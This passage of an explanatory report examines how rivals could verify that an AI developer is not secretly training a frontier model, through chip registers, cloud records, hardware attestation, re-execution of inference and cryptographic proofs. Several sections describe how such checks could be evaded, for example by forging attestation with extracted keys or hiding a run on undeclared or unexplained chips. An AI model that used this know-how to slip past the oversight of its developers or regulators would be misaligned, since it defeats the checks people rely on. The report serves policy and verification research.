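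His answer about resale points to a weakness in a manufacturer's records. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. A register would have to follow every later sale as well as the first. CNAS had proposed a similar requirement to notify the Commerce Department of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

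Recording the owner's name may not reveal who controls the chips. McGuire, citing *The New York Times*, notes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore company became its owner. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then received billions in financing and spent billions on chips. An entry naming Megaspeed as the owner would have been correct, but a verifier would also have needed to know who was paying for the chips.

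### Checking where a chip is

A location check would let an owner show that a chip is still roughly where the register lists it. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air and allow 1,500 kilometres. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, so a slow reply proves very little, though a fast one can prove that the chip is outside China.

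The check fails if someone extracts the secret key and uses it to answer from another device. It also doesn't work on chips that are offline or too old to support it. Treating every chip that doesn't respond as suspicious would produce many false alarms, because chips break down, sit in storage and are retired. If 1% of the 13 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 didn't respond for innocent reasons, that would be 130,000, most of the number needed for a reference run.

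Precision is also a problem for a rival that doubts an American developer. A location check accurate to within hundreds of kilometres can distinguish Malaysia from northern China, but not a declared data centre in Virginia from an undeclared one nearby. Even an exact location would not show whether the chip was training a model or serving customers.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. The bill would allow facility inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman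 who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

The three options would provide very different evidence. A company's own statement is barely stronger than a press release, while a signed reply from a chip is difficult to fake without the chip's key. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March makes inspections optional and requires them only to be "periodic", which might give owners time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports the objection. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

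In early December, Congress was close to adding export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Legislators had proposed adding three in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In November, Newsroom America listed the Chip Security Act among three bills that legislators were still considering. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval leaders needed to attach three such bills, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear which location checks would survive.

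Even the strictest version would do little to verify a training delay at an American company, because the House text covers only chips exported or transferred abroad.

### What an American laboratory could disclose

An American developer can buy or rent chips legally, so a secret training run would leave few of the clues that exposed the smugglers. Customs records would match, and there would be no black-market broker. New export rules in November required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but they exempt companies with headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The smuggling estimates show how easy it is to lose track of chips after a sale, but they are not evidence that any American developer has hidden some.

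The developer also has disadvantages that smugglers do not. It needs a very large number of chips for one job, and the spending would appear in its accounts. At the prices in the Supermicro case, hardware equivalent to 161,000 H100s would cost about $2.9 billion, a sum that a listed company would have to conceal from its auditors. Renting would cost less but would create contracts and invoices at a cloud company.

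An honest developer, unlike a smuggler, wants outsiders to know how many chips it has. It could make several disclosures without waiting for a law or an agreement with its rivals.

| Disclosure | What it would establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum fleet size, by type of chip | A figure that rivals can test against other evidence | Chips the developer left out |
| Confirmation from chip suppliers and cloud companies | Whether the total matches sales and rentals | Suppliers that nobody named, and chips that a partner pays for |
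| A commitment to a full list of serial numbers | That the developer has not changed the list since | Chips that were never on the list |
| Random checks by an outside evaluator | That listed chips exist and are where the list places them | What the chips computed |

The maximum matters most in a chip count because a minimum does not rule out another 161,000 chips. Companies usually advertise a minimum, as Anthropic did in April with its "over one million" Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 is 875,000 H100-equivalents wide, more than five times the size of the reference run. If suppliers confirmed a maximum to within 5%, the uncertainty for a fleet of 1.19 million would fall to about 60,000.

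A false declaration would be riskier if the developer committed to its chips' serial numbers by publishing only a fingerprint of the list and giving the list itself to an evaluator. If a whistleblower later produced the serial number of a chip the company was using, the evaluator could check whether it was on the list. Repairs could also expose missing entries. If 1% of the chips in a hidden reference run failed and went back to the manufacturer, the manufacturer would have about 1,600 serial numbers to compare with the list.

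These disclosures would reveal a developer's capacity and, over time, how fast it was growing. Rivals could use this to guess when the developer's next model would arrive. Publishing exact locations would also help attackers. The evaluator could keep the details confidential and publish only the maximum and whether the checks supported it.

A developer that rents its hardware would need its suppliers' permission for much of this. But those suppliers could confirm the size of the fleet fairly easily, because they already count the chips they rent out to bill for them.

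## Cloud records and signed reports from the hardware

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, so other companies hold much of the evidence about what those chips are doing. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has, how they are connected and roughly how busy they are. Chips can also sign reports about the software they are running. Cloud records are reliable only if the supplier is honest, and signed reports only if the owner of the machine can't tamper with it.

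### What a cloud company can see

Frontier developers rent whole clusters, often for years. The cloud company installs and connects the chips, supplies power and cooling, and replaces chips that fail. To do this, it needs records of which chips each customer has, which switches connect them, how much power each rack draws and how much data crosses the network. It usually cannot read the customer's code. A customer that rents whole machines can also run its own job scheduler, and the cloud company never sees that scheduler's logs.

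During a declared pause, a cloud company could confirm the maximum number of chips the developer held. It could also list every group of more than, say, 5,000 chips with fast links between them and describe the traffic on those links. Pretraining traffic would span thousands of chips, whereas chips that serve customers exchange most of their data within small groups that each hold a copy of the model. Traffic patterns would be less useful for detecting reinforcement learning, because its traffic partly resembles that of serving customers.

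Besides monitoring, a cloud company could use its control of the switches to slow the links between small groups of chips during the pause, similar to Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip groups. Slowing these links would have little effect on chips that serve customers. The smaller-scale research that Anthropic continued during its delay might need larger groups, which the developer and the verifier would have to agree on in advance.

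Spending records are less informative. Large customers reserve capacity years ahead. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that such commitments could reduce Anthropic's margins if demand slows. An invoice for reserved chips may therefore be the same whether the chips trained a model all month or sat idle.

Published totals for compute spending are too large to reveal a single training run. Two articles give totals based on Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its share offering. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the figure in its title, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Renting the chips for the reference run would cost at most about $1 billion, less than 0.2% of the lower figure.

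Each cloud company can also vouch only for its own chips. Suppose a developer had 1.19 million chips, Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic, and the supplier of one-tenth of them refused to take part. Those 119,000 chips could complete about a third of the reference run in six weeks and nearly three-quarters in 90 days. An undisclosed supplier could provide enough chips for the whole run. A rival would need statements from every supplier, and an auditor would have to check the list of suppliers against the developer's payments.

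### Suppliers that are also investors and competitors

The largest cloud companies are rarely neutral about the developers they supply.

| Developer | Who supplies most of its compute | Why a rival might doubt the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | All three build competing models and have invested in Anthropic or agreed to |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon | Microsoft is a major shareholder and builds its own models |
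| Google DeepMind | Google | The supplier and the developer are the same company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, with some rented capacity | For most of the fleet, they are the same company |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | They are the same company |

By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed to invest a total of $8 billion in Anthropic, part of it in later instalments. Google has also invested billions in the company. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI, which also promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

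A cloud supplier that has invested in the developer has a reason to keep quiet about a secret run, because exposing it would reduce the value of its shares and might lose it a customer. A supplier that competes with the developer would gain from exposing the run, but rivals might suspect it of exaggerating. Google supplies Anthropic, competes with it and has invested in it, so it has reasons both to hide a secret run and to expose one. Statements from several suppliers would be more convincing than a statement from one, because a developer that spread a hidden run over three clouds would need all three suppliers to stay silent.

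The large American cloud companies are publicly traded, so a false public statement could expose them to the same kind of legal trouble that Anthropic could face.

Google, Meta and SpaceX run most of their own data centres, so no outside supplier can confirm what the chips there are doing. Anthropic may move in that direction, because Forlini reports that it plans to set up its own data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could no longer vouch for any chips it moved into them.

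### The American rule on remote access

Until recently, American export law required cloud companies to find out very little about who used their chips. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to them. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country. *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies.

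The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after it receives the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one.

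Data centres must therefore carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns or controls them indirectly. They can't avoid the duty by declining to ask, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate failure to look.

The threshold is low compared with a frontier training run. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The reference run would exceed it by a factor of more than 200. Even if a developer divided the run evenly among fifty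 sites, each site would exceed the threshold about fourfold. The rule also adds together "linked data centers", sites networked to work as a unified whole.

For most customers, the data centre has to establish who they are but does not have to find out what they are computing. However, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A data centre that relied on this exemption would need to know what its customer was running.

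The rule would do little to verify a training delay at an American company. Its limits on remote access do not apply to customers with American parents, and it does not require data centres to tell competitors what they learn. It has a separate licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, from which American companies are exempt only if exporters file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Those reports would go to the American government and cover only part of any company's fleet.

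The rule also doesn't affect chips already in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips there total more than 1.5 gigawatts, over six times the power of the reference run.

The rule still sets a useful precedent. If Congress required cloud companies to identify every customer above the same threshold, including domestic ones, they would have to know about clusters as small as about one two-hundredth the size of the reference run. A developer would then find it much harder to rent from a supplier that nobody had named. BIS issued the present rule as an "interim final" rule, which let the bureau bypass much of the usual rulemaking process, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains. The public can comment until 19 January, so the rule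 may still change.

### How attestation works

A cloud company can identify a customer without knowing what software the customer runs. Attestation is meant to provide that information. It works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with it.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint, called a measurement, of each piece of software before running it. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint.
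3. An outsider sends the machine a random number, so that the machine cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with its secret key.
5. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with those of approved software.

In an AI server, a general-purpose processor, usually from Intel or AMD, loads and manages the program, while AI chips do most of the arithmetic. The general-purpose processor can run the program inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Nvidia's confidential computing extends this protection to the AI chip, so an outsider needs trustworthy reports from both types of processor.

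A fingerprint does not show what a program does, so someone the rival trusts has to read the program and confirm that it produces that fingerprint. This is practical for the software that serves customers. An evaluator could confirm that the software never updates the model's weights, and the chips could then sign reports throughout the pause showing that they were running that software. The developer would account for those chips without disclosing its model.

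Research software is harder to approve because it may change several times a day. The developer could instead attest a more stable underlying software layer that records every job. Rivals would still need to establish what each job's code was doing, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem when the developer has deliberately disguised the code.

Even perfect attestation can prove only that a particular chip ran a particular program, so it cannot rule out a different program running on another chip. If 90% of a million-chip fleet signed reports for 90 days, the remaining 100,000 chips could complete 62% of the reference run in that time. If all million signed, the developer could still carry out the whole run on 161,000 undeclared chips without changing any of the reports.

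Counting the keys that sign reports gives only a minimum number of chips. A complete chip register would give the maximum and show which chips had not reported.

### What TEE.fail broke

Attestation also assumes that the signing key stays secret. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracted such keys from servers with current Intel and AMD processors. They attached a device that recorded traffic between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device used off-the-shelf electronics and cost less than $1,000. The attack extracted attestation keys from some machines that were fully updated and had "trusted status".

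Anyone with a stolen attestation key can put a valid signature on a false report. Researchers have used extracted keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protection. SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access to the server, so a hacker could not carry it out over the internet.

The attack exploits a design choice in how the processors encrypt memory, and Intel and AMD did not intend to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Both companies treat physical attacks of this type as outside the protection their products offer. That is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, who mainly fear remote hackers and dishonest administrators, few of whom could attach equipment to a server unnoticed.

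Verification reverses that situation, because the suspected party may own the machine. A developer that runs its own data centres has skilled engineers, a strong motive and years of access to the hardware. The equipment would cost very little compared with a training run that needs at least half a billion dollars of rented computing power.

Keeping the forgery secret would be harder. If the verifier rejected duplicate keys, faking reports for all 161,000 chips would take keys from about 20,000 eight-chip servers, and everyone who collected them would have to keep quiet. Running the model on undeclared chips would be easier, because those need no forged reports.

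Attestation is more reliable when the developer rents its servers, because the cloud company controls access to the building. The developer would need that company's help, or a lot of luck, to tamper with thousands of servers. If the developer owns the building, the verifier could put the servers in tamper-evident enclosures and inspect the seals.

A verifier also has to trust the manufacturer to design the chip honestly and protect its keys. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so a Chinese laboratory might suspect that the US government could obtain false certificates for an American developer. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing scans of a chip's physical layout with its published design, but they list doing this reliably as another open problem.

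### Protecting the largest models

Current confidential computing systems are also "typically not suitable" in practice for large-scale training or inference with the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). This is the organisers' summary of a May 2026 workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways of verifying AI development.

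An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 25 of them to hold the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model. Common training methods store about 16 bytes per weight, because they also record each weight's pending change and recent history, so training the model this way takes at least 200 chips. A frontier run uses many such groups in parallel. The protection has to cover every chip and all the data that passes between them, without slowing training too much.

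The hardware for confidential computing is improving. In May 2025 Google announced confidential computing on clusters of H100s, for training as well as inference, according to Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog. In January 2026 Nvidia said that its Vera Rubin racks, due later in the year, would protect all 72 AI chips in a rack and the links between them. The AI chips in each rack have about 20 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model of several terabytes. But a frontier training run would need thousands of racks, and no developer has announced a frontier run carried out entirely under attestation.

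The delay Anthropic announced does not depend on solving this. To support a claim that it is not pretraining, a developer can attest only the chips serving customers and leave the evaluator to check the rest. If 70% of a million-chip fleet ran approved serving software, the evaluator would have to account for the other 300,000 chips. To find the reference run, the evaluator would look for a job using more than half of them. However, if the serving chips could not yet support confidential computing at that scale, the evaluator would still have to rely on cloud records.

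Attestation would be weakest against a government. The workshop summary concludes that reports from hardware inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state would probably not be enough, and that measurements from outside could be more robust against some kinds of manipulation. For example, a stolen key alone would not let the owner change a power meter's readings to match a forged report, though those readings cannot identify which program is running.

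In the near term, confidential computing might be more useful for comparing records. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Cloud companies could use the same approach to submit their records to an agreed program that adds up a developer's chip-time and reports only whether the unexplained part is large enough for a frontier run. Existing hardware could handle this computation, and an independent evaluator could keep that hardware in its own building, out of the developer's reach. Competitors would not see one another's records, but the answer would be wrong if a supplier falsified its records or left out a cluster.

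## Prototypes that recheck a data centre's work

A verifier that doubts a developer's records can repeat some of the work they describe. If the records show that certain chips spent Tuesday answering customers with a particular model, the verifier can give that model the same questions and compare the answers. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes a system built around this idea in a working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The draft assumes the hardest case, in which the developer and the verifier are rival states, each working with its own companies.

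### How the system would work

The developer first commits to its models and training data by giving an independent body a cryptographic fingerprint of each. The developer also keeps a manifest, a running list of what its servers did and when.

The verifier then installs network taps on the cables into and out of each group of servers. A tap splits the light in an optical fibre and sends a copy of the traffic to a very simple device, which computes fingerprints of the data. Only the fingerprints leave the building. The developer keeps the data and can compute the same fingerprints from its own copy to confirm that the tap sends the verifier nothing else.

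Chips that serve customers could be split into groups as small as a few hundred chips. Most of the heavy traffic would stay inside each group, and the tap would mainly record questions, answers and files. Training is harder to record because the chips exchange far more data. The verifier would have to treat the whole training cluster as one group or use much faster taps.

Later, the verifier picks some of the fingerprints at random. The developer must feed the matching data and the settings it used into a sealed room in its own data centre. The developer, the verifier and a third party each have a small cluster there that runs the job again. The machines doing the heavy computing never receive the developer's claimed answer, so a compromised machine can't copy it. The room releases a verdict only if the clusters agree.

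A check can go wrong in several ways:

- The developer cannot produce data that matches the fingerprint. It has then failed the check outright.
- The repeated job gives a different result. The developer may have lied, but it may also have recorded a setting wrongly or had a faulty chip, so the verifier investigates.
- The clusters in the room disagree with one another. No verdict leaves the room, and both sides look for the cause.

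As with random inspections of chips, a small sample is enough even when there are very many records. If 3,000 randomly chosen jobs all match, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. The design also relies on deterrence. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the gain. If the developer would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% should be enough to deter it.

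Cankaya wants the system to work with existing chips, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the full system. It would also need guards or cameras, and defences against hidden signals sent by radio or through power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them.

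The sealed room poses the greatest risk to the developer, because machines that a rival controls would handle its model weights and its customers' data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. Two American companies could avoid much of this risk by having an embedded evaluator, who would already have access to the developer's secrets, own the machines that repeat the work.

### Why the same code can give different numbers

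An honest developer can pass these checks only if its work is repeatable, and rounding is the main obstacle to that. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

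AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and different chips and software versions group the numbers differently, which can slightly change the total because of rounding. A model uses these totals to choose each word, so a tiny difference can occasionally change a word and then the rest of the answer. The verifier could accept answers that nearly match, but a cheating developer could then hide information or extra work within the tolerance.

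The differences are not random, however. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by an American AI company, points out that a chip repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) extends this to whole models. In tests on several types of Nvidia chip, results were identical down to the last bit as long as the following stayed the same:

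- the type of chip;
- the model's exact weights, in the number format used;
- the way the developer divided the model among chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size, which is the number of requests that the chips process together.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one number per step. The exceptions were some models compressed into whole-number formats, whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

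Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In a test on one section of Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier could therefore repeat the work without the developer's type of chip, which would help a Chinese laboratory that distrusts American hardware.

Rechecking would not need many processors either. Cankaya estimates that repeating 3,200 requests a day, of 6,000 tokens (word fragments) each, would take about three current server processors for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Reproducing the rounding would take at least ten times as many, but even 30 processors would be a trivial expense. The 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreported one request in a thousand.

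Rounding can even help the verifier detect undeclared work. The last digits depend on the batch size, so they could differ from the expected ones if a developer ran extra work alongside its declared requests and left it out of the record. But some newer software, including that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, gives the same digits at any batch size, so the verifier couldn't detect extra work this way.

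Faulty chips will still cause some mismatches even when a developer is honest. According to *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), large cloud companies have found that roughly one device in a thousand silently makes errors. If each of 3,000 sampled jobs ran on eight chips, about 24 jobs would involve a faulty one. Far fewer would fail, because faulty chips make errors only under particular conditions. But a verifier that treated every mismatch as cheating would soon wrongly accuse a developer.

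### Can a whole fleet repeat its work?

Cankaya also posted the design on the web forum LessWrong, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. One commenter argued that exact repetition across a whole fleet is impractical because the mathematical libraries, the networking software, every custom program and the entire data pipeline would have to be repeatable at once. Vendors control much of that software, and any update could break the match. The commenter called this "a stack-wide re-engineering nightmare" and predicted that developers would move serious work to hardware that nobody monitors.

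Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already the norm in widely used inference software, and that developers have their own reason to want them because unpredictable numbers can make training unstable. DeepSeek has made V4's inference fully repeatable. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, arguing that each training step depends on all the steps before it, so a verifier has no sample it can check with little compute.

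A verifier can recheck training if the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, as in Shavit's design. The verifier starts from one version and sees whether the declared training leads to the next. But repeating a single hour of the reference run would take 1,000 chips nearly a week. Cankaya's experiments did not cover training, and training software is more likely to add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

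During a declared pause in pretraining, most of a developer's chips should be serving customers or standing idle, so a method that works only for inference could still cover much of the fleet. The verifier would need to handle any continuing research separately. It could confine that research to clusters too small for a frontier run, or check the training records with the more compute-intensive method.

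The commenter also objected that the AI programs Cankaya would use to judge what some jobs were for will make mistakes. If they raise too many false alarms, the verifier may learn to ignore them, which would help a cheat. Cankaya wants both sides to measure the false-alarm rate in advance and agree on how to investigate alarms, but leaves that procedure for others to design. The problem should be less severe when checking a claim that no training is taking place than when enforcing a ban on harmful uses, because whether a job changes a model's weights is a question of fact.

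Another reader asked whether the system would rule out training across several data centres, since the verifier could not easily secure the links between them. Cankaya expects larger clusters to make such training unnecessary, though Google and Microsoft have already connected distant sites for it. If developers insisted on training this way, the verifier could sample traffic on the links at random, without revealing which link it was watching.

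### Proving that spare capacity is idle

Repeating declared jobs does not show what the chips did the rest of the time. If a group of chips can produce ten billion tokens a day and the developer's verified records add up to 9.5 billion, 5% of the group's capacity is unexplained. An honest developer will often have a much larger gap, because demand falls at night and companies keep chips in reserve. The developer needs a way to show that those chips were idle.

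One method is to fill a chip's memory with random data. The verifier sends enough data to occupy all the memory, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. Random data can't be compressed, so a chip that holds all of it has no room for a model. The time limit is meant to stop the chip from fetching the data from elsewhere, since a server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond but takes one or two microseconds to get data from another server. As a side effect, the test erases whatever the memory held before.

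Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. The method therefore suits chips that will stay idle for days better than chips idle for a few minutes between requests. The timing device may also have to sit very close to the memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that replies sent over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's, and treats memory tests as an optional addition to the taps. By contrast, Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed at the AViD workshop in May that memory tests, or cryptographic proofs that a chip has erased its memory, be the basis for establishing what a data centre is doing, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. This might avoid modifying the hardware.

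The verifier can instead keep the processors busy by setting a calculation that a chip can finish on time only by running at full speed. A correct answer on time shows that the chip had no time for anything else. SAGE, an earlier research system, did this with a single AI chip. Occupying 161,000 idle chips this way would use about 225 megawatts, as much as the reference run itself. Filling their memory would use much less. The developer could also switch the chips off, with a power meter to confirm it.

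### What the unexplained share could train

Some capacity will always remain unexplained, because the verifier's estimates have errors and the developer's records have gaps. The table shows how long the reference run would take if a developer could use all of this unexplained capacity for it.

| Unexplained share | Fleet of one million chips | Fleet of four million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 289 days on 50,000 chips | 72 days on 200,000 chips |
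| 1% | About four years on 10,000 chips | About a year on 40,000 chips |
| 0.1% | About 40 years on 1,000 chips | About ten years on 4,000 chips |

If a verifier accounted for 95% of the capacity at a company with a million chips, a secret run on the remaining 5% would take more than three times as long. Accounting for 99% would make the run pointless, since rivals would have moved on several times before it finished. During a six-week delay, 5% of the fleet could complete about 15% of the run. If the fleet quadrupled, 5% of it could finish the run in less than 90 days, and the verifier would have to account for about 99% to get comparable protection.

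For pretraining, these times are a worst case because they treat the remainder as whole chips with fast links between them. If the remainder were a few spare minutes an hour on every chip in the fleet, the developer could hardly use it for pretraining. Scattered capacity would be more useful for reinforcement learning, since chips can produce attempts separately. But at the lower speeds that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, 5×10^26 FLOP of such training would take 50,000 chips between 585 days and more than six years.

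All these figures cover only the declared fleet. One reader of Cankaya's design pointed out that dealing with undeclared data centres would also require a chip-tracking system that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but said it was outside the design's scope. A developer could also combine unexplained chips in its declared fleet with undeclared chips elsewhere. If it had 50,000 of the former, it would need another 111,000 of the latter to finish the reference run in 90 days, which is about the amount of hardware that went missing in the Megaspeed case.

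### "Only inference" and reinforcement learning

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists examples of claims that these tools might one day prove, starting with "This compute is only being used for inference and not training." Proving this claim would help rule out pretraining. If sampled answers match the declared model, and those answers account for nearly all of the chips' capacity, the chips had little left for pretraining.

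A developer could truthfully claim that its chips are running inference while using them for reinforcement learning, because those chips can produce the attempts while other machines update the weights. Each attempt would match the model that produced it, so re-execution alone would not reveal the training.

The verifier can learn more by checking which models the chips ran, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the model. At the start of a pause, a developer could commit to a short list of models and agree to run nothing else on the chips it declares are for inference. A sampled answer from an updated version would not match any model on the list. The developer could still collect one round of attempts from a listed model, but it could not use those chips to collect more from the improved model.

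Such a list would be easy to accept for chips that serve customers, because the models on sale change only every few weeks. It would burden internal research more, because staff may try many versions of a model in a day. It also would not show what happens to the answers after they leave the data centre. Because the taps record the text going in and out, the verifier could look for signs of training, such as large numbers of attempts at the same programming problem. But a customer, or a company testing a finished model, might produce similar traffic.

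A more accurate claim would be that the chips ran only the listed models, that this work accounted for a stated share of their capacity, and that no machine used the output to update a model. Re-execution supports the first part, and capacity accounting supports the second. The third depends on every other machine the developer can use, so it requires the same checks on those machines and some assurance that there are no undeclared chips.

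*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that current prototypes of these checks would delay training very little, while much stricter versions would probably delay it by at least a year.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof could replace the sealed room and its three clusters. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data it used. The verifier checks the proof with a short program and never handles the model's weights.

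On 2 November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the cryptography company StarkWare. A developer commits to a model once and can then prove that this model produced a particular answer. Anthropic mentions everyday uses, such as showing customers that nobody has substituted a cheaper model, and suggests that the technique could also help verify compliance with rules on pacing AI.

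The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model that Meta has released for anyone to download. It has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
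| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 and 24 processor cores |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Extra chip-time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load tested |

FlashProve is some 40 times faster than an earlier system, zkLLM, although part of the improvement comes from a newer chip. According to Cankaya's overview, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights, or about 2.6 tokens per second.

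Proving every answer would still take at least 72 chips for each chip that serves customers, which no developer could afford, but a verifier needs proofs for only a sample of answers. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove about 9,300 answers of 1,024 tokens in a day. If the verifier chose those answers at random after the developer had committed to them, and every proof was valid, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all the answers came from a different model. Even if proofs for a frontier model took a hundred times as much computing, the developer would need only 100 chips out of a million to prove the same number of answers. Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle to using such proofs for spot checks.

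Reliability is a more immediate concern. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol works as intended. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of the work as "intermediate progress".

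For a rival worried about secret training, FlashProve's larger limitation is that a valid proof shows which model produced an answer, but not what else the chips did that day. The verifier would still need taps and a way to account for spare capacity. Proofs about training would address the rival's concern more directly. At the AViD workshop, groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computation a training run used. Cankaya notes that because these proofs work with whole numbers, reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside one remains an unsolved problem.

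### Tests on real servers

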